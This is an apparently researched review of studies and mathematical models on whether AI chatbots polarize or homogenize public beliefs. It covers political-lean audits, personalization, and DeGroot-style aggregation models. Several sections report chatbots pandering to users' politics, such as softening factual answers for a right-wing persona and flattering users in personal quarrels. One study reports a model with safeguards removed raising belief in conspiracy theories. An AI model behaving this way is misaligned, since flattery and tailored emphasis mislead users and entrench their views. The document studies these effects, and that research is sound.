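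A forced choice can also make a slight lean look extreme. A model that rates the Republican at 51 out of 100 and the Democrat at 49 may name the Republican every time. OpenAI objected that the study used a developer interface and an unusual instruction, so it didn't show what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to the percentages, including Grok's, but it doesn't explain why the two models leaned in opposite directions given the same instruction.

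The two readings are partly about different versions of Grok and different questions. Grok has probably moved to the right since early 2026, and its lean is most obvious when a user demands a verdict on a contested issue. Someone who asks it what happened in the news may get a similar answer to a ChatGPT user. xAI could also change Grok's lean in its next release, as it did between February and July.

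### The "AI Pandering" audit

The most alarming evidence of personalization comes from *AI Pandering*, a study that Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues released in March 2026. They had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of American, ranging from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, in three tones. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok over several turns, without stating their ideology outright. The chatbots moved towards endorsing the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

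This figure should be read with caution because the simulated users, themselves language models, judged whether they had persuaded the chatbot. They were instructed to win it over, and ended the conversation with one code word if they thought they had succeeded and another if they thought it was hopeless. Some of the views were also easy to accept. For example, the populist's opinions on vaccines included the claim that people have a right to question official medical advice, which a chatbot can accept without agreeing that vaccines are dangerous.

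The chatbots adapted their answers much less on factual questions. After each set of conversations, the researchers asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, and ChatGPT answered no almost every time, whichever persona was asking. Its explanations of global warming also stayed the same. But when asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, it gave a plain no to centrists and liberals more than 85% of the time, and to the right-wing activist only 60% to 70% of the time. In its other replies to the activist, it typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence.

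The chatbots' recommendations varied more between users than their factual answers did. Both chatbots recommended different news outlets to conservative and liberal users, and Grok recommended the left-wing economist Thomas Piketty only to the progressive activist. Someone who follows such suggestions could end up in a filter bubble outside the chatbot, even if all its answers were accurate. ChatGPT also recommended more health-food restaurants to the progressive activist than to anyone else.

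Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They also examined 7,674 political conversations between real people and older versions of ChatGPT, scoring the user's wording and ChatGPT's from −1 for liberal terms such as "undocumented worker" to +1 for conservative ones such as "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 higher. That is consistent with milder pandering, but a chatbot may repeat a user's term simply because the user asked about it.

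### What ChatGPT told 160 real users

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy got closer to everyday use by testing people's own ChatGPT accounts. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, they recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same election questions through each person's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer again, so repeating the questions under each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation.

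Two AI models from different companies rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), without being told which ones had used memory. Turning memory on moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. If the shift was equal for both parties, memory moved a typical Democrat's and a typical Republican's answers 0.2 standard deviations further apart, which is less than a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale.

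The judges found only 2 outright recommendations in ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers also found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized. A Republican and a Democrat asking about tariffs might both get accurate paragraphs, one opening with protected factory jobs and the other with higher prices. Neither would have much reason to suspect that the other got a different answer.

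The Center calls this analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. Individual users may also differ a good deal from the average, because ChatGPT has much more to infer a party from when someone argues with it about politics every evening than when someone uses it only for recipes.

### Why the audits disagree

Bisbee and colleagues found that chatbots moved towards their users' views most of the time, a Princeton study found a small shift, and Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots drew hardliners towards the centre. These results are easier to reconcile when we compare the study designs.

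| Audit | Users | How the chatbot learned their politics | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-Murdoch | Simulated | From a persona, or not at all | Chatbot's position compared with the user's | Hardliners pulled inward |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Simulated | Inferred over several turns of debate | Agreement, confidence and recommendations | Moved towards the user's view in 60–90% of conversations |
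| Törnberg and Schimmel | Simulated | Stated in one sentence | Answers to survey questions | Large shift for conservatives, small for progressives |
| Timoneda | Scripted | Inferred from opinions over several messages | Position on a 10-point scale, and refusals | Depends on the system and subject |
| Center for Information Technology Policy | Real | Inferred from memory | Partisan slant of the answer | 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side |

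The simulated users in *AI Pandering* argued with the model, while the Princeton participants' accounts sent ready-made questions and never replied. That difference alone could explain much of the gap. Timoneda cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which arguing with a model over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as asking a direct question. The Princeton figure is probably the better guide for someone who asks a neutral question and reads the answer. It may be too low for someone who states an opinion and defends it, because both conditions in the Princeton study leave out what a user reveals during the conversation.

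The effect of personalization also depends on how the model learns about the user. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) notes that studies of sycophancy typically state the user's ideology outright. This gives the model a clearer signal than incomplete memories of a few chats. But a clear label doesn't always increase the effect. Six of Fu and colleagues' 13 models shifted less for the most right-wing type of user than for the next most right-wing type, apparently because they began to analyse the group from the outside.

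The studies also measure different outcomes. A chatbot can approve of a user's concern, choose which facts to put first, and still get every fact right. Bisbee and colleagues' highest figures measure approval, the Princeton slant is mostly in emphasis, and tests of settled facts usually find little change. Refusals make the results even harder to compare. On abortion, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Google's Gemma refused everyone, and an audit that counted refusals as moderate answers would have classified both models as centrist.

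### Moving towards a user while pulling them inward

A chatbot can adapt to its user and still be more moderate than that user. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 on abortion when it knew nothing about the person asking, and 4.82 with strong conservatives, about two points closer to their views. But someone who wants to ban nearly all abortions is close to 0, so an answer near 5 is still an argument for compromise. An audit would therefore count the same answer as sycophancy if it compared it with the model's default, but as moderation if it compared it with the user's opinion.

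Suppose, as Burn-Murdoch did, that each conversation moves a user some fraction *w* of the way towards the chatbot's answer. For two users on opposite sides,

new gap = (1 − *w*) × gap between the users + *w* × gap between their answers

The users end up further apart only if the answers they get from the AI are further apart than their original views. This holds for any *w*, so it doesn't depend on the 20% weight that Rosen-Birch criticized. The table applies the formula to an opponent of abortion at 1 and a supporter at 9, using that weight and the lowest and highest average answers that each system gave across the range of users.

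| Chatbot | Answer to the opponent | Answer to the supporter | Gap afterwards (8 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.82 | 8.40 | 7.12 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.07 | 4.05 | 7.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.09 | 8.21 | 8.02 |

With GPT, personalization cancels nearly half of the convergence that giving both users the same answer would have produced, but they still move closer together. With Grok, the gap narrows because the supporter of abortion rights moves right, while the opponent becomes slightly more extreme. Only DeepSeek leaves them further apart, and the difference is very small. DeepSeek and Grok also refused most questions about abortion, so only a minority of users received their answers.

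The formula assumes that people move towards what they read, and it doesn't account for people becoming more certain when a chatbot agrees with them. It also compares people only with their own earlier opinions. A strong conservative who used to watch Fox News and now asks ChatGPT may be hearing more from the other side than before. For someone who used to watch the same evening news as the neighbours, even a moderate personalized answer is a step towards division.

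## Do people's beliefs change after using AI, and in which direction?

The formula for the gap between two chatbot users assumes that people move part of the way towards what a chatbot tells them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found that on average they do. In the experiment, 1,000 British adults spent three to five minutes discussing a question, such as whether to tax the rich more, with a version of GPT-5 that argued for one side. Their opinions moved about 0.2 points towards the chatbot's side on a five-point scale.

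People who started out disagreeing with the chatbot changed their opinions more than those who agreed with it, although they trusted it less and found it less persuasive. Chance may explain part of this difference, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so there was no control group to measure that drift. If people misjudge which conversations changed their minds, surveys that ask them about it are weak evidence, and experiments that measure opinions directly deserve more weight.

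### Writing with a slanted assistant

In March 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues reported two such experiments in *Science Advances*. They built a word processor in which an AI model suggested deliberately slanted ways to continue each sentence. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the people who received suggestions but accepted none, about 30% of that group.

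For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's slant, while those of the control group did not change. Warning people about the bias did not reduce the effect. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment on more than 1,500 people that found a similar shift in opinions about social media. None of this work shows whether the change lasts beyond the session.

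Naaman told Science News that AI can homogenize people's thoughts as well as their words. These experiments show that an assistant can shift people's opinions in the same direction, but not that it makes those opinions more alike. If an assistant moves everybody half a point in the same direction, the average changes but the spread of opinion stays the same. Opinions converge only if people far from the assistant's position move further toward it than people close to it. The researchers also chose the slant. If liberals and conservatives used assistants with opposite slants, the same mechanism would push them apart.

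In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The researchers did not give the model a slant. Of those 55, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves, and 27 had the model generate much of it. The proportion of neutral essays was 69% higher among those 27 than among people who wrote without AI.

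This is weak evidence that beliefs changed. The 27 heavy users chose how much to use AI, and people with no firm view may be more willing to let a model write for them. Another AI model judged whether the essays were neutral, and the published comparison covers the essays' positions, not their writers' opinions. Heavy users also said their essays sounded less like them, so the essays may have become neutral without their writers' opinions doing so.

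Even so, the text can mislead its readers. Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The revisions shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction, and some changed a student's conclusion even though the model was told only to correct the grammar. A councillor who reads a hundred letters edited this way might think local residents are more moderate than they are. Twitter users made the opposite mistake when they overestimated one another's outrage.

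### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a chatbot can correct a false belief. Its 2,190 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, while people who discussed an unrelated subject with the model changed little. The effect lasted at least two months. If believers become less convinced and everyone else's views stay the same, the public's beliefs become more alike and, in this case, more accurate.

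Later work suggests that the persuasion comes mostly from the facts. The effect disappeared when Costello's team told the model to argue without facts or evidence. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that the dialogues worked whether or not participants recognized the AI as AI. The result held even when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief.

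But the same method can also raise belief. In a 2026 study, Costello and other researchers had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that about 2,700 Americans were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. So belief fell in the original study because the researchers told the model to debunk. They also recruited and paid believers to have the conversation. At home, a believer may never raise the subject, or may ask a chatbot for more evidence for the theory.

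### Chatbots compared with search engines

Many people who ask a chatbot about politics would otherwise have used a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in an experiment with 1,147 people in Britain. Each participant researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a search engine or a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Participants rated true and false statements about all four subjects before and after their research, so the two they had not researched served as a comparison.

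Researching the subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine made people better at telling true statements from false ones. The improvement was 0.26 in the units of the researchers' statistical model, and the difference between the two tools was only 0.02. Both tools also moved people's political views on these subjects by similar amounts in a progressive direction, a shift that seems to come from looking the subject up rather than from the tool used. A further experiment with 1,711 people found no detectable difference when the researchers told GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive.

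Participants spent less than 20 minutes on their research and gave their final ratings straight afterwards. The models were older and mostly answered without searching the web. Still, the result is a useful check on the forecasts of a "technocratising force". Someone who switches from careful searching to a chatbot may learn no more than before, so the larger gains would have to come from people who previously looked nothing up.

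### Do agreeable chatbots make people more extreme?

The most widely reported evidence that chatbots harm people's judgement is about private quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, already described in a preprint (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot came away surer that they had been right, and less willing to apologize or make amends, than those whose chatbot did not flatter them. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often. If both people in a quarrel consulted such a chatbot, each could end up waiting for the other to apologize.

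*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, tested how chatbots affected the political opinions of 3,285 people. People became more extreme and more certain in their views after briefly discussing a subject such as gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate them. GPT-4o without such instructions did not significantly increase extremity, according to Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025). The validating chatbot changed opinions mostly through one-sided facts, while its flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

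Two other experiments studied longer or more ordinary use. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss personal problems with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or invest in stocks. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one for up to four minutes, or had no conversation, before deciding.

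| Experiment | Chatbot | Compared with | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 800 people | Sycophantic | Non-sycophantic chatbot | Straight after | 1.04 points surer of being right, on a 7-point scale |
| Rathje and colleagues, 3,285 people in three experiments | Told to validate | Control group | Straight after | Extremity up 2.7 percentage points, certainty up 4.0 |
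| Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people in four groups | Sycophantic | Neutral chatbot | Over three weeks | No significant difference in certainty |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, 1,510 people | Ordinary | No chatbot | Straight after | Gap between opposite sides 0.22 standard deviations smaller |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, the same people | More sycophantic | No chatbot | Straight after | No significant change in the gap |

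The Cheng experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a franker one, so it cannot show whether people would be better off with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot and found that it brought opposite sides closer together. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

About 62% of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's existing leaning. The other 38% opposed it, and someone deciding alone might have thought of few of those. People who consulted the chatbot were also more accurate on questions with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic version, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77% and the convergence disappeared. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users have learned to discount a normal amount of flattery, which fits their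 finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more.

These decisions were mostly economic puzzles, and few participants would have seen their answers as part of their identity. Opinions on abortion are probably harder to move. On political subjects, the best comparison is the ordinary GPT-4o in Rathje's experiment, which did not make participants' views significantly more extreme. So far, experiments show that developers could build a chatbot that makes people more extreme, but not that the usual products do so.

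### More certain but closer together

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 44.5% of respondents said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, and 4.8% said they felt less certain. The organization concludes that AI reinforces beliefs more strongly than social media does. However, these are self-reports, and the survey had no comparison group. People can also become more certain without AI reinforcing a belief they already held, as when someone asks whether a mushroom is poisonous and gets a clear answer. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how certain they felt after each conversation, reported certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks.

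People can also become more certain while their beliefs converge. Suppose two people put the danger from AI at 3 and at 7 on the 0-to-10 scale, each with an uncertainty (a standard deviation) of 2. Both then read the same new evidence, which points to 5 and is about as reliable as what they knew before. If they weigh old and new evidence equally, as Bayes's rule requires here, their estimates become 4 and 6 and their uncertainty falls to 1.4. Both are more certain, and the gap between them has halved. The same would happen if the evidence were wrong and the real danger were 9.

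Now suppose a sycophantic chatbot shows the first person evidence that points to 3 and the second person evidence that points to 7. Their uncertainty again falls to 1.4, but neither estimate moves. A survey that recorded only certainty would give the same results in this case as in the previous one.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses the second case mathematically. A sycophantic system selects examples that fit the user's hypothesis, so even a perfectly rational user who takes them for a fair sample grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points over three rounds among the 105 people who used an unmodified GPT model, and it rose similarly among those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Another group saw random examples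 of the true rule, including numbers that contradicted their guesses.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, people became more confident in their decisions while the two sides moved closer together. The results probably differ because the chatbots supplied different amounts of contrary evidence. A chatbot that only confirms a person's guess makes them more confident without bringing them closer to people who disagree, but one that also raises objections can do both.

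### Chatbots built to argue

Some researchers have designed chatbots to reduce polarization by disagreeing with people. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel tested three styles of disagreement on 1,035 US adults. One chatbot bluntly opposed the user's position on a subject such as gun regulation or the war in Ukraine. A second acknowledged the user's view and hedged its own. A third did the same, but also asked questions and paraphrased the answers. People who talked to the third chatbot became less extreme and less hostile to those who disagreed with them, and were more willing to discuss the subject with human opponents.

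Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked whether a chatbot is needed. They had 469 Americans argue with a chatbot about a political question and 58 others write an essay alone, then repeated the exercise on a new question 14 days later. Some participants defended their own view, and others had to defend the opposite one.

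In this study, defending one's own view against the chatbot worked better straight afterwards than playing devil's advocate, which classroom research suggests opens people's minds. People who defended their view to the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who defended it in an essay. Their affective polarization also fell by 0.33 more, but there were so few essay writers that this difference could be due to chance. People who argued against their own view gained nothing extra from using the chatbot, and across all conditions the chatbot had no general advantage over the essay. Defending one's own view to the chatbot also left people less supportive of democratic norms than defending it in an essay.

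There is less demand for chatbots that challenge users than for ordinary ones. Rathje and colleagues also tested a disagreeable chatbot, which reduced extremity by 2.3 percentage points, but people considered it highly biased and preferred the agreeable one. When 500 people tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one over the neutral and challenging versions. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one. People may want about as much agreement as they already get. A company could probably remove some flattery without losing users, but might struggle to sell them a chatbot that argues with them.

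### Why individual effects don't add up to a social one

In an experiment, people are assigned a conversation that they might otherwise never have. Pew found that 8% of US adults consulted chatbots about the elections. If those conversations narrowed the gap between the camps by 0.22 standard deviations among users, and users came equally from both camps, the gap across the whole population would shrink by less than 0.02 standard deviations.

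Some groups use AI more than others. A chatbot could moderate the views of everyone who asks it about vaccines and still change little overall if the people with the firmest views never ask. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this kind of selection and found no sign that people wanted AI most for the decisions where it produced the least convergence. But their participants were choosing among tasks in a paid study, which differs from deciding at home whether to test a cherished belief.

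Effects also fade at different rates. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* on nearly 77,000 British adults who had talked about politics with chatbots, most of which had instructions to persuade them. Among those the researchers contacted again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. Repetition could make up for some of that loss. If each conversation shifts an opinion by *e*, and a fraction *r* of the shift survives until the next conversation, the total approaches

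long-run shift = *e* / (1 − *r*)

The long-run shift is about 1.7 times that of a single conversation if a user has one conversation a month and *r* is 0.4, and about five times if the user has one a week and the effect fades at the same steady rate. The formula assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful, since a user who has heard an argument nine times has little left to learn from it. It also assumes that the chatbot keeps pushing in the same direction.

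People also talk to one another, as Lazarsfeld's voters did, and chatbots may change how much they do. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version felt less need to discuss it further with someone close to them than those who got the neutral one, by 0.26 standard deviations. However, participants in the three-week trial did not spend less time with other people, and nobody has shown that chatbots reduce the need people feel to discuss politics with others. If they do, they could reduce the variety of arguments people hear without changing anyone's opinion during the chatbot conversation.

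### What a population study would have to measure

To find out whether AI is fragmenting or homogenizing a society's beliefs, researchers would have to follow a random sample of people for years, including those who never use a chatbot. They would need to record each person's position on a range of questions, and how certain the person is, so that they could measure the distance between camps separately from the spread within each camp. Some of the questions should have known answers, to show whether people are converging on the truth. The other questions need a different standard, and *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a benchmark for telling beneficial influence from harmful.

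The study should also ask people what they think others believe, because Abdulhai and colleagues' edited essays suggest that these perceptions could change even if private opinions don't. It would also need to record the answers people received, and what they would have read or whom they would have asked instead.

The sample size needed to detect a small change is a serious obstacle. Suppose researchers gave half of each camp access to a chatbot and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.02 standard deviations in the gap between the camps. By the usual formula, they would need about 310,000 people, or about 110,000 if an earlier survey of the same people predicted their later answers well (with a correlation of 0.8). Even then, as in the Facebook experiments, the comparison would miss any effects that reach both people with access and people without it.

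Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing whole places, as Campante and Hojman did with television, which reached some places before others. Chatbots reached most countries almost at once. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023, but that was probably too early and too short to affect public opinion. Companies still release features such as memory and AI search summaries in some countries before others, so researchers could compare countries with and without a feature, provided they survey people before it arrives.

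## What happens when a whole population learns from AI?

Nobody has yet tracked how a whole population's beliefs change as it learns from AI, so researchers have used mathematical models to work out what might happen. A model can follow a belief from a chatbot to its users, from the users to their friends, and from what they all write into the chatbot's next version. Experiments on individuals leave out most of these steps. The results depend heavily on what each model assumes about how people learn, so they are better for identifying when AI would make a society's beliefs more accurate than for predicting whether it will.

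### Averaging the beliefs of people one trusts

Most of these models build on one that the American statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Everybody starts with an estimate of some quantity, such as the chance of a recession next year. In each round they replace it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, which can include their own:

*pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = Σ *Tᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*(*t*)

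Here *pᵢ*(*t*) is person *i*'s belief in round *t*, and *Tᵢⱼ* is the share of trust that *i* places in person *j*. Each person's shares add up to 1 and never change. People in this model are naive in that they don't notice when two friends are repeating the same rumour.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied whether people who learn like this end up with the right answer. They end up with the same answer if a chain of trust leads from everyone to everyone else and beliefs don't swap back and forth. Somebody at each extreme must then listen to someone with a less extreme estimate, so the extremes move inwards. The final belief is an average of the starting beliefs, weighted by each person's influence, which is high when influential people trust them.

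Suppose everyone starts with the truth plus an independent random error. Golub and Jackson proved that a large society's beliefs converge to the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the society grows. Otherwise, that member's error never averages out.

Suppose everyone places 10% of their trust in a commentator, who places 10% in the public and 90% in their own opinion. The commentator's influence is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1), or one half, whether the society has a thousand members or 300 million. A handful of prominent people can do the same damage as one. Golub and Jackson note that how fast a society agrees is unrelated to whether it agrees on the truth.

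### An AI that learns from its users

A popular chatbot resembles this commentator, except that it also learns from what the public writes. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such an AI to DeGroot's model. It has no information of its own. It averages people's beliefs and passes the result back to them:

*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρ* *a*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*) Σ *αᵢ* *pᵢ*(*t*)

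*pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *βᵢ*) Σ *Tᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*(*t*) + *βᵢ* *a*(*t*)

The AI's output in round *t* is *a*(*t*). The training weight *αᵢ* is how much person *i*'s beliefs count in the AI's training data. It might be high for someone who posts online all day and almost zero for someone who never posts. The reliance *βᵢ* is how much person *i* depends on the AI instead of other people. The persistence *ρ* is how much of its previous output the AI keeps at each update, so an AI with a low *ρ* updates quickly.

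The AI's first output is the weighted average of everyone's starting beliefs. Meanwhile, people listen only to each other for one round, after which the two equations apply. Everyone's information is equally good in this model, so the most accurate belief available is the plain average of all the starting beliefs. The AI can move the population closer to that average or further from it, but only by changing how much each person's information counts.

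### A majority, a minority and one AI

Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority, and people are four times as likely to have a link to any given member of their own group as to any given member of the other, a tendency known as homophily. A majority member then has eight links to the majority for every one to the minority, and so gives the majority 8/9 of their trust. A minority member has two links to the majority for every four to the minority, and so gives the majority 1/3.

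If the majority starts with a belief of 1 and the minority with a belief of 0, the final belief equals the majority's share of influence. An accurate average would be 0.667, because the majority is two thirds of the population.

Without AI, the majority moves to 8/9 (0.889) after one round and the minority to 1/3 (0.333). The minority listens to the majority three times as much as the majority listens to the minority, so the majority has three times the influence and everyone settles at 0.750. Segregation gives the majority's information too much weight even without AI.

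Now add an AI with a persistence of 0.5, on which everyone relies with a weight of 0.3. Give the majority 0.9 of the training weight. The AI's first output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the next round goes as follows:

majority: 0.7 × (8/9 × 0.889 + 1/9 × 0.333) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.849

minority: 0.7 × (1/3 × 0.889 + 2/3 × 0.333) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.633

AI: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 0.333) = 0.867

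| Round | Majority | Minority | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.333 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.849 | 0.633 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.753 | 0.847 |
| Final | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.832 |

Acemoglu and colleagues also derive the final belief directly, as a weighted average of the three numbers in round 1. The AI's weight follows from the commentator's formula. People give the AI 0.3 of their trust and it gives them 0.5, so its weight is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. The rest goes to the two groups:

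0.375 × 0.9 + 0.515 × 0.889 + 0.110 × 0.333 = 0.832

If the training weight on the majority is 0.667, its share of the population, the sum becomes

0.375 × 0.667 + 0.443 × 0.889 + 0.182 × 0.333 = 0.705

The AI that over-represents the majority roughly doubles the error of the network alone, from 0.083 to 0.165. The representative AI cuts the error to 0.038 but doesn't remove it, because people still talk to each other and the network still favours the majority. Removing the error would take a training weight of about 0.60, slightly less than the majority's share.

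For example, suppose the majority rates the danger of AI at 3 out of 10 and the minority rates it at 9, with an average of 5. Beliefs would settle at 4.5 with the network alone, 4.8 with the representative AI and 4.0 with the unrepresentative one.

Both AIs also bring the groups together faster. After three rounds, the groups are 0.08 apart with either training weight, compared with 0.17 without AI. The gap narrows by the same amount whether the AI improves the public's beliefs or makes them worse, so convergence alone doesn't show which is happening.

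In this example, the AI helps if the majority's training weight is between about 0.44 and 0.75. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that when the majority is twice the size of the minority and both groups rely equally on the AI, any weight above 0.8 makes beliefs less accurate at every level of segregation. When reliance on the AI is low, giving the minority more than half the weight helps only at intermediate levels of segregation, so this isn't a safe remedy.

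The weights matter only if the two groups start with different averages. In large groups whose members make independent errors, both averages would be close to the truth, so an AI could weight them almost any way without doing harm. The weights can do harm when errors are correlated, as when most of the majority gets its information from the same few sources. A slant from the developer is another problem, because raising the AI's first output by 0.1 would raise the final belief by 0.0375, however large the population.

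### How fast should the AI update?

Developers don't know exactly how segregated a society is or who relies on their product. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore asked whether any training weight would improve accuracy across a whole range of societies. They proved that there is a threshold for persistence. Below it, when the AI updates quickly, essentially no weight works for the whole range. Above it, some weights do. (Their proof requires the range to include very segregated societies. With a majority twice the size of the minority, homophily has to range from above 4 to beyond 40, so the worked example is just outside it.)

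The reason is that a fast AI learns from beliefs that the network and the AI itself have already distorted. How much correction those beliefs need differs from one society to another, so a weight that helps in one can do harm in the next. A slow AI mostly keeps its first output, which reflects what people believed before they influenced each other. The worked example gives these final beliefs:

| Persistence | Majority training weight 0.9 | Majority training weight 0.667 |
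|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (fast) | 0.818 | 0.712 |
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.705 |
| 0.99 (very slow) | 0.896 | 0.669 |

Slow updating therefore helps only if the weights are representative. The final belief then comes very close to 0.667, but with unrepresentative weights it gets worse because the AI preserves a bad sample. Real chatbots probably combine slow and fast updating, since their training data may be many months old while web search lets them repeat what people posted this morning.

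### One AI or several?

People have long learned about some subjects from sources close to them, such as a local newspaper or a professional body, which Acemoglu and colleagues call local aggregators. In this version of their model, there are two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one. The true value is 1 for both topics, and people's beliefs start at 0 on the topic they know nothing about. Each local aggregator learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does.

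The table applies this to the same two groups. With local aggregators, people give a weight of 0.3 to the aggregator for their own topic and 0.1 to the other.

| Source | Final belief on the majority's topic | Final belief on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| One AI, majority training weight 0.9 | 0.832 | 0.168 |
| One AI, majority training weight 0.667 | 0.705 | 0.295 |
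| Two local aggregators | 0.869 | 0.543 |

A single AI has to use the same weights for both topics, so improving on one makes it worse on the other. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that local aggregators always improve beliefs on both topics compared with having no aggregators, and that replacing them with a single AI always makes beliefs worse on at least one topic.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the model gives each local aggregator the right experts from the start. In practice people often disagree about who the experts are. The model also treats ignorance as a firm belief in 0. If farmers in one valley discover a crop disease, people in the city have no opinion about it, and most would accept the farmers' report rather than average it with a belief of their own. Still, the danger in the minority's column is real. When only a small group has noticed a problem, an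 AI trained on the same mix of voices for every subject can drown that group out.

### What personalization would preserve

A personalized chatbot adapts to the user instead of the topic. Suppose each group in the worked example has its own AI, which learns only from that group and talks only to it. Acemoglu and colleagues don't examine this case, but a small change to their equations would cover it.

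| AI | Distance between groups after three rounds | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.750 |
| Shared, majority training weight 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.832 |
| Shared, majority training weight 0.667 | 0.08 | 0.705 |
| A separate AI for each group | 0.43 | 0.750 |

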